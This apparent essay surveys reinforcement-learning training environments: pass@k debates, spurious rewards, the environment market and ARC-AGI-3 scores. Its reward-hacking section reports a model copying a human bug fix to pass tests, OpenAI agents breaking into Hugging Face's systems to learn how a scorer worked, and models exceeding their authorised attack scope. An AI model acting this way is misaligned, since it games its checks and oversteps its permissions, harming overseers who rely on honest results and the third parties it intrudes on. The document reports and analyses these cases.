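In SPIRAL, also from 2025, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters played a simplified poker game with only three cards against copies of itself. Its scores on mathematics tests rose by 8.6 per cent, although the game contains no algebra or geometry. SPIRAL suggests that the model learned habits useful in both poker and mathematics, such as working through cases and estimating expected values. Self-play also supplied a curriculum, as in hide-and-seek.

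The model may have learned these habits from playing poker, or poker may have led it to use habits it had already picked up from text. This matters to designers because an environment that only draws out existing abilities will be of little use to a model that lacks them.

### New abilities or old ones?

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that current reinforcement learning mostly draws out what is already there. They asked how often a model finds at least one right answer in k attempts, a measure called *pass@k*. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

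pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the original model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises this to 60 per cent on the first but cuts it to zero on the second. The average score rises from 1 to 30 per cent with one attempt per problem, but falls from 92 to 50 per cent with 256 attempts if one correct attempt is enough to solve a problem.

Yue and colleagues tested language models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better than the originals when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had many. The researchers concluded that training had made the models choose their better solutions more reliably but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

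A group at Nvidia soon disagreed in a paper called *ProRL*. They suspected that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow, so they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model had failed in every attempt.

This is good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen a model's choices. But a model that fails every attempt may still have some ability to solve a problem. If the original model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it, 256 attempts would include a success only about 2.5 per cent of the time. Still, a designer who raises that chance to near certainty has achieved something that would be very hard to get by sampling, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

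Zeng and colleagues add to the case for varied environments. They started with a later version of the ProRL model, whose progress had nearly stopped after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training. Training it in all 400 of their environments raised its average on six reasoning tests by 3.4 points. Continuing the original training raised it by only 0.5 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. The model could evidently still improve, but its old tasks were no longer a good way to improve it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety of environments and how much from their adjustable difficulty.

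A controlled experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in 2025 suggests that a new ability might be the ability to combine skills a model already has. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the functions could not have appeared in the model's original training data. They first taught the model the functions one at a time. Reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another then enabled it to solve longer chains than it had practised, but reinforcement learning on single functions did not. A designer who wants this result has to include tasks that require combining skills.

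### Rewards from a coin toss

When a model improves in an environment, researchers normally assume that it learned from the rewards. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this assumption in the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the checker with random numbers, so that a right answer was no more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers raised its score by 24.1 points. The Llama and OLMo model families mostly gained little or nothing from such rewards.

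Training with random rewards tends to strengthen whatever a model already does most often. The researchers traced this to the algorithm's limit on how far the model's probabilities can change in one update. Without that limit, the effects of random rewards should roughly cancel, because they favour right and wrong answers equally. Qwen's answers tended to be better when it wrote out computer code as part of its reasoning, and training increased how often it did so from 65 per cent of the time to over 90. Models without a similarly useful habit had nothing comparable for the training to strengthen.

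Other researchers suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that it could often complete a test problem when shown only the first part. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, correct rewards reliably improved its performance but random rewards did not.

Both explanations make it harder to credit a gain to an environment. In Shao's experiment, only 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain depended on the checker being right. If the researchers had tested a new set of mathematics problems without the random control, they might have credited the whole gain to the design of the problem set.

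Many of the studies of environments used Qwen models, including those by Xi and colleagues and *EnvFactory*. The gains that random rewards can produce in these models are unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 88 on WebShop, where the model had to learn to use an unfamiliar shop, but they could more plausibly explain a change of five points on tasks it didn't practise. Liu and colleagues used Llama, which makes this problem less likely, and Zeng and colleagues compared further training on new and old tasks from the same starting model. Researchers could measure how much an environment's scoring rule contributes by training another copy of the model in the same environment with random rewards and subtracting its gain.

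### What nobody has measured

In a June 2026 survey of the field, Li and colleagues describe building environments as still largely a matter of trial and error. Researchers have good ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but much less developed ways to measure its variety, complexity or realism. Liu, Mehta and others use these features to explain their results.

The survey also calls for *scaling laws*, formulas that would predict how a model's abilities grow with the number of environments, their variety, their complexity and the length of their tasks. Existing curves mostly show the effect of the number of environments alone. A formula for one feature could mislead a designer if features interact, as they did when varied goals helped evolving circuits only in combination with extinctions.

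Researchers also cannot reliably predict which environments a particular model can learn from. This would complicate the survey's most ambitious proposal, a map of which environments develop which abilities, such as planning or long-term memory. The evidence from TextCraft and BabyAI suggests that designers would need a different map for each model and might have to redraw it as the model learns.

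## What the record of frontier development shows

AI companies have trained far larger models than any in those experiments. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's evolution anchor was about 10^41, so evolution used more by a factor of

10^41 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14

or two hundred trillion. If Grok 4 is anything like a general intelligence, its developers seem to have found an enormous shortcut.

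### What the comparison leaves out

Errors in the estimate for Grok 4 hardly matter at this scale. Epoch AI often has to work from hints, and it labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative, with a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Its estimates also cover only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. But even if those experiments took a hundred times as much computation as the final run, evolution would still have used about two trillion times as much as they did.

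The training text is a much bigger problem. Suppose a billion people wrote it, each had lived for thirty years (about 10^9 seconds), and a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. Their brains would then have performed 10^9 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 10^33 operations, two million times as many as Grok 4's training. Evolution produced those brains, so a full account would also have to include the original 10^41 operations. The ratio shows how little computation a company needs to build on what evolution and culture have already produced, but not how much anyone would need without them.

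A child also starts with much that it didn't have to discover. Cotra's lifetime anchor, at 10^28 FLOP, is only twenty times the compute used to train Grok 4. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, training runs would pass the lifetime anchor within two years but take about twenty to reach the evolution anchor.

The comparison with evolution also assumes that training has produced general intelligence, as evolution did. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may eventually date the creation of AGI to around that time, and perhaps to the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside evaluators doubt it.

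### What the companies buy

Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people who build or buy training environments. Environments for mathematics and coding came first because a program can check the answers. Demand is now growing for environments that involve office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, often in copies of commercial software. One founder said AI companies look for whatever is valuable and quantifiable. Another thought mathematics problems were easy to make but that training on them didn't transfer as well to other abilities.

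A company can sensibly buy an environment because it is valuable or easy to score, but these qualities don't imply that it will produce general ability. A company that wants to sell an accounting assistant may buy a thousand accounting tasks even if they make the model better at nothing else. The commercial record therefore only partly reflects a search for environments that produce general intelligence.

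The interviewees' rules about difficulty resemble the ones that worked in Kinetix. Several wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 15 per cent in eight attempts and 73 per cent in 64. A task that the model solves about 70 per cent of the time may be ready for replacement. One researcher also wanted tasks that draw on shared skills. These rules come from experience, and the interviewees offered no controlled comparisons to support them.

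A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack, an office messaging program, can cost $300,000. Most individual tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, so a cheap, badly made task can waste more money than it saves. Such tasks are common, and one researcher complained that people have an AI write copies of websites that are too buggy to use for training.

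Estimates of total spending differ by a factor of up to a hundred. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had *discussed* spending over $1 billion on environments in the next year. Fehler (2026), *RL environments for agentic AI*, a guide from the data company Prolific, describes the same spending as *planned*. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from an investment firm, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments, and forecasts that this will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Zhan, another investor, says in *The RL Environment Land Grab* that the leading companies are budgeting billions.

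Even a billion dollars spent on buying environments would be small compared with the cost of computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Environments can still matter, because companies also build many of their own and a cheap input can be essential.

Sellers of environments naturally favour the view that environments are what now limits progress. Fehler writes that the worlds AI agents train in, rather than scale, are now the constraint on them, and Scale AI, another seller, says that leading models increasingly need realistic simulations. They may be right, but sellers often can't see how customers use their products. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much to produce examples for models to imitate.

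The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has invested in Prime Intellect, which works on environments. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that he is optimistic about environments but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically". If he is right, companies may be building useful training environments but using a poor search process in them.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

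Zhan also claims that environments made by people are "gameable by construction", and he prefers companies that base rewards on physical measurements, such as tests of new materials. His claim is too sweeping, since nobody can game a Sudoku puzzle with a correct checker, but people who build environments share his concern. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, even though models' behavior had improved over the previous year.

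Suppose a model's task is to fix a bug in a real program. The builder gives it a copy of the program from just before human programmers fixed the bug, and a set of tests checks the model's repair. If the copy still includes the project's later history, the model can look up the human repair and paste it in. Every test then passes and the model gets full reward, so training makes it more likely to look for the answer next time without teaching it anything about finding bugs. Barber and Denain point to an example of a model looking up the repair this way on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

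Tests can also reject good work. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems in February 2026, it reported that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But a company that trained a model on such problems would penalise correct repairs and reward whatever passed the tests.

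Some unintended behaviour is more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the next month that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. That doesn't identify the training that led to the attack, but one would expect agents to take an interest in the scorer when their reward had often depended on satisfying one.

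OpenAI later built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This was a big improvement, though only on one test that OpenAI designed itself, and it didn't last. OpenAI then dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

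### Games without instructions

Even with perfect graders, a high score is weak evidence of general ability if the test resembles the training. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tries to avoid this problem with 135 small games, which it describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so factual knowledge is little help.

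The Foundation's developers also checked that each game was new. They asked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Researchers who count training environments could use the same check to avoid counting a hotel database and an airline database as two very different environments.

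For each level a model completes, its score is roughly

(actions a typical successful human needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1 per cent on that level. Later levels also count for more, so a total of 30 per cent doesn't mean that the model finished 30 per cent of the games. The Foundation tried each game on ten people and kept it if at least two of them finished. Humans can therefore solve all the games, as the Foundation states, but many people failed some of them.

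The best scores rose very quickly during 2026:

| When | Model | How the model kept track of the game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own features | 99.9% |

The July record comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last two rows differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

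TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, rather than the roughly thirteen times implied by that comparison.

The harness alone raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Astra on the standard harness. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features and its extra reasoning turned off. OpenAI had already found something similar with Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history without changing the model itself. Much of what had looked like a lack of general ability was evidently trouble remembering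 earlier turns. DeepMind also found in its experiments with AdA that memory strongly affected how well an agent adapted.

With its memory working properly, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its plans, in a shorthand it invented as it went. This is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's opinion from the spring that models reason well only in areas where they have plenty of knowledge and exact feedback during training.

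However, Astra may have practised on similar games. The Foundation explains how this could happen at a company, deliberately or not. A model invents new tasks in the style of a benchmark and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the company trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, very little in the real test is new to the model. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

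Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra and ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation keeps most of its games private and made them unlike the public ones, which should make lookalikes less useful, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data. The score is therefore consistent with two explanations. Astra may have learned to explore unfamiliar games by writing software and answering science questions. That would be strong evidence of cross-domain generalisation, and environment designers would want to know which tasks produced it. Alternatively, Astra may have trained on a vast number of small puzzle games, in which case the result is closer to what XLand achieved.

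Studies of how the models play don't settle the matter either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used AI coding tools to compare the models' recorded reasoning with a winning strategy that staff had written for each public game. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, one finding was that the models kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Sokoban and others they knew from training, so their earlier experience was sometimes a handicap.

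Claude Opus 5 did far better a few months later. ARC Prize credited the model's stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That may well be an accurate description of how it played, but it doesn't explain what in its training made the reasoning stronger.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and they measure efficiency only in actions, not money. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or $475 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they solved it.

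### Dividing the credit

In its announcement, OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), not to its environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, argue that major gains are coming from more computation for reinforcement learning, but that companies are still improving pre-training. More computation doesn't necessarily mean better environments, since a company can use it for more attempts at the same tasks.

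Outsiders also can't hold computation fixed and look at what else changed. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5, at a time when OpenAI was shifting its effort towards post-training. Total computation therefore can't explain GPT-5's improvements by itself. Better environments, algorithms, data or some mixture of these could explain them.

The ingredients may also depend on each other so much that the gains can't be divided exactly between them. Suppose a model never solves any of a company's new accounting tasks, so practising them teaches it nothing. Better pre-training raises its success rate to 3 per cent, and practice then raises it to 70. Pre-training alone added 3 points and the environment alone added none, while the other 67 points needed both. To find this out, the company would have to train four versions of the model, using the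 old and new pre-training, each with and without the environment.

Companies can run such comparisons on small models and probably do, but they seldom publish them. DeepSeek's comparison of general tool-use tasks with coding and web search was an exception. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave secrecy about training priorities as one reason companies build environments themselves, and two founders said customers pay four or five times as much for an environment that no competitor can buy. A company that pays this premium has little reason to tell its rivals which environments worked.
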